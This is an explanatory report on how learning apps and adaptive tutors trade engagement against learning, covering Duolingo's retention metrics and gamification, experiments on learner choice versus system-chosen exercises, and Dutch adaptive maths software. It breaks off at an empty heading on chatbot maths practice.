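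The app randomly assigned each of 5,751 learners to one of three kinds of recommendation for two weeks. The first was one fixed sequence for everybody, designed by the app's team. The second, collaborative filtering, recommended items that people with similar histories had used. The third, knowledge-based filtering, recommended items according to the outcomes they contribute to. The last column of the table divides average mastery by average sessions.

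| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Total mastery | Mastery per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,856 | 6.16 | 0.390 | 0.063 |
| Fixed sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 0.464 | 0.082 |
| Knowledge-based filtering | 1,932 | 5.02 | 0.421 | 0.084 |

Learners using collaborative filtering came back most often but had the lowest mastery scores, so a designer who looked only at sessions would have picked that method. Learners on the fixed sequence scored 19 per cent higher in 9 per cent fewer sessions. Click rates would not have helped the designer choose, because learners clicked on about 30 per cent of recommendations under every method.

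Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence produced the strongest learning, but their data support a weaker claim. Learners were not tested at the start, so someone who already knew how to perform ablution would get full marks for it. The formula also favours any method that leads learners to more quizzes, because an untested skill scores zero even if the learner has it. If full marks on an outcome are 1, the average learner in even the best group demonstrated less than half of one outcome. The researchers did not establish that the differences between methods were statistically significant, and they suggest a larger, longer experiment.

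The experiment is still useful evidence that optimising for engagement can lead to a different design from optimising for learning. It does not support giving learners more choice, because the method with the highest mastery score recommended the same sequence to everyone.

### What Duolingo measures

Duolingo, the language app, is the best-documented example of a company that optimises engagement on a large scale. It had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). In its *Shareholder Letter Q1 2026* (2026), Duolingo says it evaluates engagement primarily by counting daily active users. Anyone who engages with the app on a given day counts once, so a person who spends two minutes on an easy lesson adds as much to the total as one who studies for two hours.

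Duolingo says its priorities for 2026 are user growth and better teaching. Its *Shareholder Letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) sets a target of 100 million daily users in 2028 but no comparable target for how much those users should learn. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the company set aside $11.4 million in one quarter for a company-wide staff bonus that depends on a goal for growth in daily users.

The retention figure Duolingo watches most closely is the share of current daily users who return the next day, CX Dive (2026) reported after an August earnings call. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) put the company's record retention at 84 per cent. Chief executive Luis von Ahn said on the call that next-day return had risen by about one percentage point in a year and that tiny changes in it compound.

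The model behind the two-activity example, in which anyone who misses a day never comes back, shows how. Without the ten-day limit, a user who returns each day with probability r will use the app for an average of

1 ÷ (1 − r) days

If every user has an 83 per cent chance of returning the next day, a run of daily use lasts 5.9 days on average. At 84 per cent, it lasts 6.25 days, about 6 per cent longer. The model is only a rough guide, because real users differ from one another and often come back after a break, but it explains why a company would work hard to raise the rate by a single percentage point.

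Duolingo pursues these gains through A/B tests, in which it randomly gives users different versions of the app and compares what they do. Sanders (2026), in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the company runs hundreds of these tests every week and that they have mainly improved retention. In the most recent month, it ran about 90 per cent more experiments than a year earlier, with about 10 per cent more employees. Von Ahn calls this process the Green Machine. In AllMind AI's transcript, *Q2 2026 Duolingo Inc Earnings Call* (2026), he describes testing hundreds of changes, measuring their impact and doing more of what works.

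What counts as working depends on what the company can measure quickly. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual return rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a rise from 83 to 84 per cent, each version needs about 22,000 users. Duolingo can find that many among its daily users very easily, and it has a first answer the next day. To find out which version taught more Spanish, the company would have to wait weeks or months and then persuade users to take a test, including those who had stopped using the app. The company does test for learning as well, according to Subscription Insider (2026), which reports that its product tests focus on retention and learning effectiveness. But a team that runs hundreds of tests a week will probably have much better information about retention.

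### Streaks, reminders and energy

A streak gives users a reason to come back every day, even when skipping a day wouldn't harm their learning. In June 2026, Duolingo ran a one-time campaign that let users revive lost streaks. According to Subscription Insider, the campaign restored 15.4 million streaks, nearly 8 million of which belonged to people who had no active streak when it began. Duolingo (2026) attributes that quarter's faster user growth to the campaign, product changes and marketing.

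The campaign shows how engagement can rise separately from learning. Restoring a streak does not itself teach anything. It might lead to more learning if people then resume their lessons, but the number of restored streaks can't show whether they did. Duolingo used a similar approach in partnerships with two video games, whose players earned rewards only by returning to Duolingo on several days. According to Sanders, von Ahn said these users stayed with the app because the rewards helped them form a habit.

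Duolingo has published the most technical detail about its reminders. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), its researchers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles describe how a bandit algorithm chooses the wording of each user's daily reminder. The algorithm counts a message as successful if the user completes a lesson within two hours. Some messages are "sleeping" because they don't apply, such as praise for a streak that the user does not have. Messages also become less effective when repeated, so the algorithm lowers the score of a message it has just sent and lets the score recover over the following days. In a live test, the algorithm increased daily users by 0.5 per cent and retention of new users by 2 per cent compared with the previous system. At Duolingo's present size, a 0.5 per cent increase would be more than 300,000 people a day.

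A user can still ignore a reminder or let a streak end. *Duolingo beat every estimate Wall Street had*, an analysis by The Next Web (2026), argues that the company's main advantage over AI tutors is its streaks, leagues and social pressure, which make "opening the app feel like a daily obligation rather than a choice". This is one journalist's judgement. Many users presumably welcome the pressure, because they want to learn a language and know they would otherwise watch television. Others may have lost interest in the language and only want to keep their streak, and next-day return does not distinguish between the two groups.

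Duolingo also uses its tests to settle disagreements between groups of users. In 2025 it was replacing Hearts, which free users lost when they made mistakes, with Energy, which runs down as they do exercises. According to StatementDog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a record of an earnings call, some of the most active free users objected. But Energy increased daily users, revenue and time in the app overall, and the company planned to give it to everyone by the end of the year. Although the loudest complaints may come from a small minority, these objectors were among the users who practised most, and a change can raise the average while making the app worse for them.

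### Chasing points

Some users stop trying to learn and start playing for rewards. Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) studied this on Duolingo in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*. Gamification is the use of game elements, such as points, badges and leaderboards, outside games. The researchers define its misuse as fixating on these elements so much that it distracts from learning. But they also cite research in which gamification improved students' performance on learning tasks by as much as 89 per cent.

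The researchers searched Duolingo's forums for 29 keywords, including "streak", "cheat" and "harmful", and collected 357 posts and 30,618 comments from 2012 to 2021. They then interviewed 15 adults who said they had misused the app's game features. They sorted the reasons for the misuse into active ones, for which users accepted responsibility, and passive ones, in which users felt pushed into it.

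| Reason | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Active | A user climbed the leaderboard without caring what the lessons taught |
| Playfulness | Active | Users treated the app as a game and studied the language elsewhere |
| Challenging the system | Active | An interviewee paid for a hacking tool in protest at a change to the points |
| Dark nudges (designs that steer people towards harmful choices) | Passive | Users who had met their daily goals dropped to a lower league |
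| Compulsion | Passive | A user did "countless lessons" without trying to remember the words |
| Herding | Passive | An interviewee cheated because everyone else on the leaderboard seemed to be cheating |

The leagues show how a design can produce this behaviour in someone who began with good intentions. At the time of the study, Duolingo put users into random groups of 30 each week and ranked them by experience points. Someone learning the Japanese alphabet could be ranked against someone practising French grammar. One user complained of dropping out of the top league after earning 800 points in a week. The app described a goal of 50 points a day as "extreme", but a learner who met it every day would earn only 350 points a week.

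Points also made some activities more attractive than their learning value justified. Users could earn points easily by repeating stories or the first skill in a course. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the learner does the optimising. The company's count of daily use and the learner's points can both rise while she repeats words she learned months ago. One interviewee described "seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification". A forum user reported practising until three in the morning and straining a wrist and shoulder.

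Streaks caused different problems. One interviewee could study only at weekends, so a daily streak was useless to him, and he suggested a weekly one. Another user's brother abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. The streak had kept him returning, but losing it may have given him a reason to stop.

These accounts cannot show how common misuse is. The researchers deliberately recruited people who had misused the app and selected forum comments using keywords that would find complaints. Even in that material, misuse accounted for only about 21 per cent of complaints. All the interviewees were beginners in the languages they were studying, and Duolingo has changed a great deal since 2021. The study also relies on users' own judgements of what they failed to learn, and someone who feels guilty about chasing points may still have learned a fair amount.

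The interviews and comments are better evidence of what some users wanted to decide for themselves. Requests to make gamification optional came up 157 times in the forum data and 15 times in the interviews. An off switch would let a competitive learner keep her league and let another learner study without one. It might also mean that fewer people return the next day, since those who turned off streaks would have one less reason to come back. A company that judges features only by retention would then have a reason not to offer the switch, even if the people who used it learned more.

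### The case for getting people to turn up

An app can only teach people who open it. Learning a language takes hundreds of hours, and on a phone each lesson competes with games, messaging and video apps whose makers also optimise engagement. If Duolingo removed its streaks and reminders while other apps kept theirs, many of its users might spend the time elsewhere. Von Ahn's stated aim, repeated in the February 2026 letter, is "a future in which people want to spend their time learning".

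Duolingo also argues that growth and good teaching support each other. Learners who notice that they are improving are more likely to come back and to recommend the app, and a larger audience makes it easier to pay for better lessons. The company published 20,500 course units in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1,800 per quarter in 2024. Sanders reports that after the cost of a call fell from about 30 cents to well under one cent, Duolingo moved Video Call, an AI conversation feature, into a cheaper subscription, where about ten times as many people can use it. The company also expected to give up more than $50 million in bookings in 2026 by reducing friction for free users, such as adverts and prompts to subscribe.

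A trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee supports the first part of this argument. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that the learning platform Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much the tutor could teach a student who used it regularly, but it does show that making a tutor available is not enough to get students to use it. Duolingo's methods, such as streaks and leagues, are only one way to increase use. A teacher might also do so by setting aside twenty minutes of a lesson for the tutor.

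There is little independent evidence on how much Duolingo users learn. Loewen, Crowther and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile-assisted language learning*, followed nine people who studied Turkish on the app for a semester. The participants improved, and those who spent more time on the app tended to improve more. This fits the company's argument, but the sample was very small, and the most motivated participants may have both practised more and learned more from each hour.

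The weak point in the argument is the assumption that people who use an app more also learn more. As in the two-activity example, extra sessions can hide a fall in how much each one teaches. In the prayer app, learners with collaborative filtering had 9 per cent more sessions than those on the fixed sequence, but their mastery per session was 23 per cent lower. An app that increases use without reducing what each session teaches will leave its users better off. Duolingo may well have done this, but figures for daily users and next-day return can't establish it.

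Duolingo's history shows how a company can miss gradual harm. For years, it increased income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction to its free app. The company now believes this friction partly explains why its user growth slowed. It could notice the damage because it constantly counts daily users. But if a long series of small changes made lessons slightly more pleasant and slightly less instructive, the company could not detect the problem from its count of daily users, which might even rise.

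A fair test of learning would have to include the people who quit, and this could favour the more engaging app. For example, 1,000 people might start studying with each of two language apps. After six months, 300 are still studying with the first app, which uses streaks and reminders, and they have gained an average of 10 points on a language test. Only 200 are still studying with the second, which uses neither, but they have gained an average of 14 points. Comparing only those who stayed would favour the second app. But if the people who quit gained nothing, the first app produced an average gain of 3.0 points per person who started, and the second produced 2.8.

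Duolingo has begun to collect better data on learning. The May 2026 letter describes a new session at the end of each unit that checks whether learners have mastered the material. The results give the company information about how well each unit teaches, so its experiments could optimise for something closer to learning than whether users return the next day. Duolingo also reports that the average Video Call user now speaks more than twice as many words as a year earlier, although this measures practice rather than ability.

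The mastery check also prevents learners from deciding when to move on, because they must pass it to continue. That may help a beginner who would otherwise rush ahead and get lost. It is less helpful for someone who is travelling to Madrid on Friday and wants to skip the office vocabulary unit to get to the one on ordering food.

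## Do learners do better when they choose what to study?

One argument for letting learners choose what to study is that they may have good reasons the app has no record of, such as a traveller who wants to skip office vocabulary. Another is motivation, since people who work harder at what they have picked usually learn something from the extra practice.

One argument for letting the system choose is that a beginner like Maya would have to know which skills she lacks to pick the right exercise, and lacking them makes that hard to judge. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," says Angel Chung, who developed an AI tutor for Python programming, in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026). Learners who are free to choose may also keep practising what they can already do, because familiar exercises are more pleasant than hard ones.

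Both sides can be right, because learners who choose what to study may practise more but learn less from each exercise. Suppose choosing makes Maya do 25 per cent more exercises, but she picks them less well than the software would and learns 20 per cent less from each. She then learns the same amount in total as she would have if the software had chosen (1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00). A trial would find that she did more exercises but got the same test score, which is roughly what several experiments have found.

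### A Python course in three versions

Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, built a short online Python course and randomly assigned 79 novice programmers, mostly university and community college students, to one of three versions. Two versions gave learners a map of the concepts and let them open any lesson or exercise. One of these also showed bars with the learner's estimated skill and recommended exercises for review, for continuing or for a challenge. The third version showed the bars and recommendations but no map. When learners clicked "next", the software picked an exercise using a form of knowledge tracing. They could read the related lesson or go back to earlier material, but they had to attempt the exercise before getting another.

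The participants studied on their own for about a week and then took an hour-long test.

| Version | Learners | Median exercises completed (of 43) | Median test score (of 39.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, less information | 23 | 43 | 23.0 |
| Free choice, more information | 25 | 43 | 23.5 |
| Software picks the next exercise | 31 | 29 | 21.8 |

Learners with free choice did far more exercises. A randomly chosen person from either free-choice group had a 71 per cent chance of having completed more exercises than a randomly chosen person from the third group. But test scores barely differed, with gaps of less than one point between versions after allowing for earlier programming courses and confidence at the start.

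Xie and colleagues suggest that choice made people more motivated, based on the number of exercises completed. The map could also explain that number, because it showed people how much was left. One participant without it complained of not knowing how many topics there were. The test result is also less conclusive than it looks. With so few learners, the estimated gaps have a margin of error of more than five points either way, about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit or a real harm.

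The participants' comments suggest why extra activity might not have raised scores. Some of the strongest learners used their freedom well, trying an exercise first and returning to the lesson only if they got stuck. Several weaker learners worked through the map from top to bottom and left to right, and met exercises that needed concepts they had skipped. One wrote of the next lesson that "it would have been more helpful if it was just given". The recommendations did not help these learners much. Experts had set the model's parameters using only about 15 responses, and participants complained that its suggestions jumped around.

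### A mystery game with a guided tour

A system can give learners some choice without giving them full control. *The agency effect* (Taub, Sawyer and colleagues, 2020) compared three versions of Crystal Island, a game in which students learn microbiology by investigating a disease outbreak at a research station. In the first version, students could go anywhere after a short tutorial. In the second, they had to visit five buildings in a fixed order and read every book, question every character and complete every quiz before leaving each one. Afterwards, they could move between buildings as they liked. In the third, students only watched a 91-minute video of an expert playing.

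The researchers measured learning with a 21-question test before and after the session. They scored each student's improvement as a share of the improvement still available:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

A student who went from 12 to 15 would have a gain of 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33.

| Version | Students | Average minutes | Normalised gain | Interest (1 to 7) |
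|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 68 | 64 | 0.255 | 4.7 |
| Guided tour, then freedom | 38 | 83 | 0.345 | 4.5 |
| Video only | 32 | 91 | 0.154 | 2.5 |

The guided group clearly learned more than the video group. Its lead over the free explorers was about a third of a standard deviation, but if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100. An earlier analysis of 105 students had found a statistically significant lead, which weakened when the researchers added 33 more students. Later writers have sometimes left out this uncertainty. For example, *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, cites the study as showing that moderate agency led to better learning than either extreme.

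It is also unclear why students on the guided tour learned more. The tour removed choices, but it also made students read everything, and they spent 51 minutes gathering information while the free explorers spent 26. A teacher who set the same reading might have achieved the same result. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since students who played longer did not learn significantly more than others in their own group. *The Effects of Autonomy on Emotions and Learning in Game-Based Learning Environments*, a study of 96 undergraduates playing the same game, also found the largest gains with partial agency after adjusting for session length. The two studies may share participants, however.

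Students who took the tour were about as interested as those who explored freely, and both groups were far more interested than those who watched the video. For these students, having something to do seems to have mattered much more than choosing the order to do it in.

### Why the reviews seem to disagree

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are often cited on opposite sides of this question. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies of choice and motivation and found a clear benefit. Karich, Burns and Maki (2014), in *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology*, combined 18 studies of computer-based teaching and found almost no benefit.

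Both express their results in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and an effect of 0.05 to the 52nd.

| Review | Outcome | Average effect of having a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patall and colleagues | Feeling competent | 0.59 |
| Patall and colleagues | Performance on the task | 0.32 |
| Patall and colleagues | Intrinsic motivation (interest in the task itself) | 0.30 |
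| Patall and colleagues | Effort | 0.22 |
| Patall and colleagues | Later learning | 0.10 |
| Karich and colleagues | All outcomes combined | 0.05 |

Much of the disagreement between the two reviews disappears when we compare only their results for learning. Patall and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 has a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.21, and it fell to about 0.05 when they adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished. Karich and colleagues found small effects on both behaviour and academic results, with larger effects on behaviour. The two reviews therefore agree reasonably well that choice does more for how people feel and act than for what they learn.

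The motivation estimate may also be somewhat high. Published studies in the Patall review reported about twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.41 versus 0.20), and adjusting for missing studies reduced the average from 0.30 to about 0.21.

The reviews also covered different kinds of choice. *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that the computer-based programs let students control things such as pace, sequence, practice and review. These decisions affect what a student learns, so a bad one can do harm. Many of the motivation studies offered choices without that risk, such as which names should appear in a reading task. Choices that were irrelevant to the teaching raised motivation by an average of 0.59, compared with 0.24 for relevant ones. That difference was not reliable under the more cautious of the two statistical methods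 that Patall and colleagues used, but it fits poorly with the idea that choice motivates people by letting them direct their own learning.

Choices about incidental details can sometimes improve learning too. In an experiment by Cordova and Lepper, included in the same review, 56 children used a maths program, and some of them could choose details of its fantasy story. Those who could choose enjoyed the program more and scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on the later test. *Student Agency and Game-Based Learning* (Nguyen, Harpstead and colleagues, 2018) describes such designs as giving students a sense of control without the risk of poor decisions about their learning. In the paper's own experiment, fifth and sixth graders could play a set of maths games in any order. Most followed a dotted line that happened to connect the games on the screen, and they learned about as much as children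 who had to play in a set order.

An app could offer dozens of choices like the details of a story, earn the motivational benefit and still decide everything that matters.

When learners don't choose for themselves, who or what chooses for them may also matter. In experiments from the same review, Iyengar and Lepper told some children that an experimenter had chosen for them and others that someone close to them had. In one experiment, white American children learned most when they chose for themselves. Asian American children learned 1.44 standard deviations more when they chose than when an experimenter did, but 0.66 less than when someone close to them did. Each comparison involved only about 30 children, but the results suggest that some learners do well when they leave a decision to someone they trust. Researchers would have to test whether anyone trusts software in that way.

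Computer-based teaching has changed greatly since these reviews. The newest study that Karich and colleagues included dates from 2012, before today's AI tutors. But Karich and colleagues had also expected better technology to change the answer when they updated a 1996 review that found little effect, and they still found little effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control In Computer-Based Learning Environments*, which covers programs that mostly ran on the Apple II, reports an effect on achievement of −0.04.

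### Overruling a learner's choice

Most of these experiments compare people who had a choice with people who did not. A better test is to ask everyone what they want to study and then give only some of them their choice. If learners choose well, those who get their choice should learn more.

The Patall review includes several experiments of this kind that measured learning from a text. A positive number means that people who got what they chose did better on the test than people whose choice the experimenters overruled.

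| Experiment | What people chose | People compared | Difference in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schraw and colleagues, first study (1998) | A text to read | 38 | 0.15 |
| Schraw and colleagues, second study (1998) | A text to read | 121 | 0.04 |
| Tafarodi and colleagues (1999) | Names used in the text | 28 | 0.68 |
| Tafarodi and colleagues (2002), women | Details irrelevant to learning | 35 | 0.01 |
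| Tafarodi and colleagues (2002), men | Details irrelevant to learning | 37 | −0.39 |

The largest experiment found almost no difference, and the small ones found effects in both directions. People's own impressions were more favourable. In the first study by Schraw and colleagues, participants who got the text they wanted rated their learning 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who did not, five times the difference on the test. A company that judged a choice feature by asking users whether it helped them learn could easily be misled.

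Overruling people's choices seems to lower their motivation. The gap in motivation between choosers and non-choosers was 0.43 when the non-choosers knew that an experimenter had denied them their choice, and 0.28 when the experimenter had simply assigned them something. An app that asks learners what they would like to practise and then ignores their answers might therefore do worse than one that never asks.

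These experiments are limited because a preference for one text over another reveals little about whether a learner can spot gaps in her own knowledge. The choice of which words to restudy or which skill to practise is more relevant. Xie and colleagues cite a 1972 experiment on learning foreign vocabulary as evidence that too much agency over such decisions can be harmful. There is more evidence from research on physical skills, though it doesn't concern memory for facts. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments in which people controlled some aspect of their own practice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, McKay and colleagues estimated a benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, which they regard as not yet distinguishable from zero.

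### How a cautious learner can waste her practice

An average near zero could hide learners who choose well and others who choose badly. In *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) simulated learners with different habits for choosing skills. They based the simulation on records from 261 students who had used tutoring software for solving equations or interpreting graphs. In each round, a simulated learner picked a skill and the software picked a problem that used it. The simulation then generated right or wrong answers and updated its estimates of the learner's mastery. Rounds continued until the estimate for every skill reached 0.95 or a stopping rule ended the run.

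The researchers gave the learners eight strategies for choosing skills. Some learners worked on their weakest skill, some on the skill closest to mastery, and some alternated between skills or finished one before starting another. Others picked at random. The most cautious learners picked whichever skill would lose the least if they did badly.

That last strategy keeps learners practising what they already know, because of how knowledge tracing updates its estimates. With the simulation's slip rate of 0.10, guess rate of 0.20 and learning rate of 0.22, a single wrong answer would cut an estimate of 0.60 to about 0.34, but an estimate of 0.995 only to about 0.97. A learner who wants to protect her progress bar will therefore choose the skill she has already mastered. If she answers correctly, the estimate for that skill rises further and makes it an even safer choice next time, while the estimate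 for the other skill stays at 0.60.

The researchers counted overpractice, meaning practice on skills that had already passed the mastery threshold.

| Strategy | Equations | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Average of the other seven | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Most cautious, limited to skills just below mastery | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Most cautious, limited to weaker skills | 12.9 | 14.5 |

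Preventing the cautious learners from choosing mastered skills solved nearly all of the problem, and the same limits made little difference to most of the other strategies. A designer could therefore block mastered skills and let learners choose freely among the rest. The results also suggest that a good strategy helps less than one might expect. On the graph problems, the other seven strategies produced almost the same amount of overpractice, even though one of them picked skills at random. The average graph problem involved more than eight skills, so a learner probably practised much the same skills whichever one she picked.

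The simulation shows what cautious study habits would lead to without showing how many learners have them, though Noh and colleagues refer to earlier research that observed this kind of caution in real students. The simulated learners never change their approach, whereas a real student might get bored after ten easy problems. They also never gain motivation from choosing and never give up, so the simulation leaves out the main argument for choice. It doesn't directly measure how far the cautious learners neglected their other skills. It also counts all practice beyond 0.95 as surplus, although some of it might help a real student remember the skill later.

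### The strongest recent case for system control

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of a Python tutor. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month course with lessons, practice problems and a chatbot that held back answers until they had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to one fixed sequence of problems, which went from easy to hard within each module, or to a sequence in which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

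The algorithm uses right and wrong answers, along with a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts a student needed and how good her conversation with the chatbot was. Asking for an explanation counts as better than asking for the answer. The algorithm uses this information to estimate where she started in the module, how fast she is learning and how high her performance could go. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should leave her performing best and gives her its first problem. It repeats the process after each problem, using her new results.

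At the end, the students took a written exam without digital devices. After adjusting for students' backgrounds and schools, the researchers found that those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

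| Group | Gain from the adaptive sequence |
|---|---|
| All 770 students, before that adjustment | 0.156 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 |
| Students with some Python experience | 0.008 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 |

This is better evidence than most studies of adaptive systems provide, because it comes from a long course in ordinary schools and from an exam that students took without help. Engagement and learning also rose together. Students with the adaptive sequence finished about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them, and a statistical analysis linked nearly all of the gain to that extra time and effort. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign engagement, so something else may explain the link. In the Python course that Xie and colleagues tested, learners with free choice completed more exercises without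 scoring higher. The comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that extra effort on well-chosen problems helps more than extra problems.

The trial has some weaknesses. The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers, and the main result leaves out 277 of the 1,047 participants, including those who dropped out and those the researchers suspected of cheating. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

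More importantly, nobody in either group chose their own problems. The trial shows that an adaptive sequence can beat a fixed one, but students who picked the difficulty themselves might have scored lower than both groups or matched the adaptive group. Some experiments have combined learner choice with an adaptive algorithm, and they are more relevant to this question.

### When choice has helped

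The most plausible condition for choice to work is that learners already know something about the subject. In Taipei, the algorithm barely helped students who already knew some Python, so a school would probably lose little by letting them pick their own problems. It helped beginners more, so they had more to lose. But knowledge doesn't guarantee good choices. Xie and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which more knowledgeable learners who could choose how they prepared for problems fell into unproductive habits such as guessing. Age is an even less reliable guide. Karich and colleagues found that control made more difference for schoolchildren than for college students, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested.

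Choice has also worked better in small amounts. In the review by Patall and colleagues, making two to four choices raised motivation by 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for a single choice and 0.32 for five or more. Three to five options per choice seemed to work best, though that pattern could be due to chance. The clearest benefit for learning comes from Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010), who let students choose between two homework assignments that covered the same material at a similar, intermediate difficulty. Students with a choice enjoyed their homework more, tended to complete more of it and scored higher on the unit test. Because a teacher had made sure that both options were suitable, the students could gain motivation without the risk of choosing badly.

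There is little evidence that useful information helps learners choose what to study. Adding skill bars and recommendations to the free-choice Python course raised the median test score by only half a point. Part of the problem was the information itself. The software estimated each concept separately, so one learner was rated "expert" in a late section and "novice" in an early one, and concluded that the bars were just decoration. Learners found the map more useful because it showed which concepts depended on others, but many treated it as a route to follow.

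A learner also needs a reason to care whether she chooses well. The students in the homework study had a unit test coming, but the people in the Python course earned a $50 gift card for attempting most of the concepts and completing a survey, whatever they scored, so a poor choice had very little consequence for them. No experiment described here tested whether people chose better when more depended on it. But Patall and colleagues found that outside rewards can cancel the appeal of choosing. Choice raised motivation by 0.35 standard deviations in studies that offered no reward, but had almost no effect (−0.01) in the five samples where people also received a reward unrelated to their choice. If the same holds for points and streaks, adding a menu of lessons to an app that already uses them may not make its learners any keener.

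## Does relying on a system weaken a learner's ability to direct their own study?

A system that picks good exercises could still harm a learner who later has to study without it. Suppose the maths app chooses all of Maya's exercises for three years, and at fifteen she has to revise for her exams alone. She might plan her revision worse than if she had chosen her own exercises.

The worry is that the software makes decisions learners could have made themselves, and that they later become worse at making them. To test the second claim, researchers have to take the software away and compare learners who relied on it with similar learners who never did.

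The comparison group matters because a child who has never planned her own study has no planning skill to lose, but she may fail to develop it. Her planning could improve every year and still fall further behind that of children who practise planning.

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work, such as calculation, planning or checking, to a tool. It is often sensible, since a pupil who uses a calculator for long division has more attention left for the rest of the question. It becomes a problem if she needs the skill later and has not practised it.

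### What software takes over in Dutch maths lessons

Many Dutch primary schools use adaptive software for maths practice. Inge Molenaar of Radboud University has studied this software for years. In a statement for the Jacobs Foundation, she writes that most learning technologies take over control and monitoring from learners.

The program Gynzy shows how this works. It rates each pupil's ability and each problem's difficulty, and normally picks problems that the pupil has about a 75 per cent chance of solving. In the simplest rating systems of this kind,

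chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A pupil with an ability of 2.0 would get problems with a difficulty of about 0.9. If she starts making mistakes, the system lowers her rating and gives her easier problems. She doesn't have to notice that she is struggling or decide what to do about it.

Molenaar, Horvers and Dijkstra (2019) point out in *Young Learners' Regulation of Practice Behavior in Adaptive Learning Technologies* that a learner using an adaptive system still controls how hard she tries. They studied 71 pupils aged 10 to 12 in four classes. In two classes, pupils set themselves goals before each lesson and judged afterwards how close they had come. Pupils in the other two classes did a puzzle instead. Setting goals had no conclusive effect on effort, accuracy or learning.

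The pupils who set goals often misjudged how well they were doing, some too generously and others too harshly. A pupil who overestimates her skill may stop practising too soon, and one who underestimates it may carry on for too long. This is a good reason to let software assess their progress, since it has a record of every answer. But these pupils had yet to learn to judge their own progress, and they would get little practice at this important skill if the software always did it for them. The study had no group of children who had never used adaptive software, so it can't show whether the software contributed to the pupils' errors.

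Molenaar's later project aims to return decisions to pupils as they become able to make them. *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation*, a report on the project from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, describes four degrees of control.

| Degree | What the software does | What the pupil does |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | Chooses problems, with extra adjustment for pupils who keep struggling | Solves them |
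| Co-regulation | Chooses problems and displays the pupil's progress | Follows her own progress |
| Shared regulation | Chooses problems at the difficulty the pupil asks for | Sets the difficulty |
| Self-regulation | Gives no AI support | Makes the decisions herself |

By July 2025, the project had results for the middle two degrees. Pupils who could see their progress did more problems and got more of them right, but the effect on their learning was not yet conclusive. When pupils could also set the difficulty, their use of that control had a complex relationship with their motivation. The team was still preparing the first and last degrees and had not yet studied long-term effects on pupils' ability to regulate their own learning.

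Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues (2025) examine the third degree more closely in *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners*. For a week of maths lessons, 98 Dutch pupils could ask Gynzy for easy, medium or hard problems, which they had about an 85, 75 or 65 per cent chance of solving. Some never changed the setting, some made a few changes, mostly towards hard or mostly towards easy, and others switched often among all three. The pupils learned during the week, and Kooi and colleagues think they chose difficulties that suited them. However, the study had no group for whom the software alone set the difficulty, and each lesson began with 20 minutes of teaching, so the choices may not have caused the gains.

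The researchers had to drop one of the three topics because Gynzy's problems on it had too little variety. A pupil could ask for an easier problem and not get one because none existed, so she would have learned very little about how to choose.

None of these studies took the software away and asked pupils to plan their own practice. *Who regulates?* (Herold and Seufert, 2025) did compare learners who chose their next step with learners whose system chose it. The 102 university students learned about equally well either way, and were about equally confident that they could cope with the material. Short messages recommending what to study next improved recall and confidence. Each of the four versions had only about 25 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also tested only the immediate effect of letting a system decide.

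### Maths practice with a chatbot

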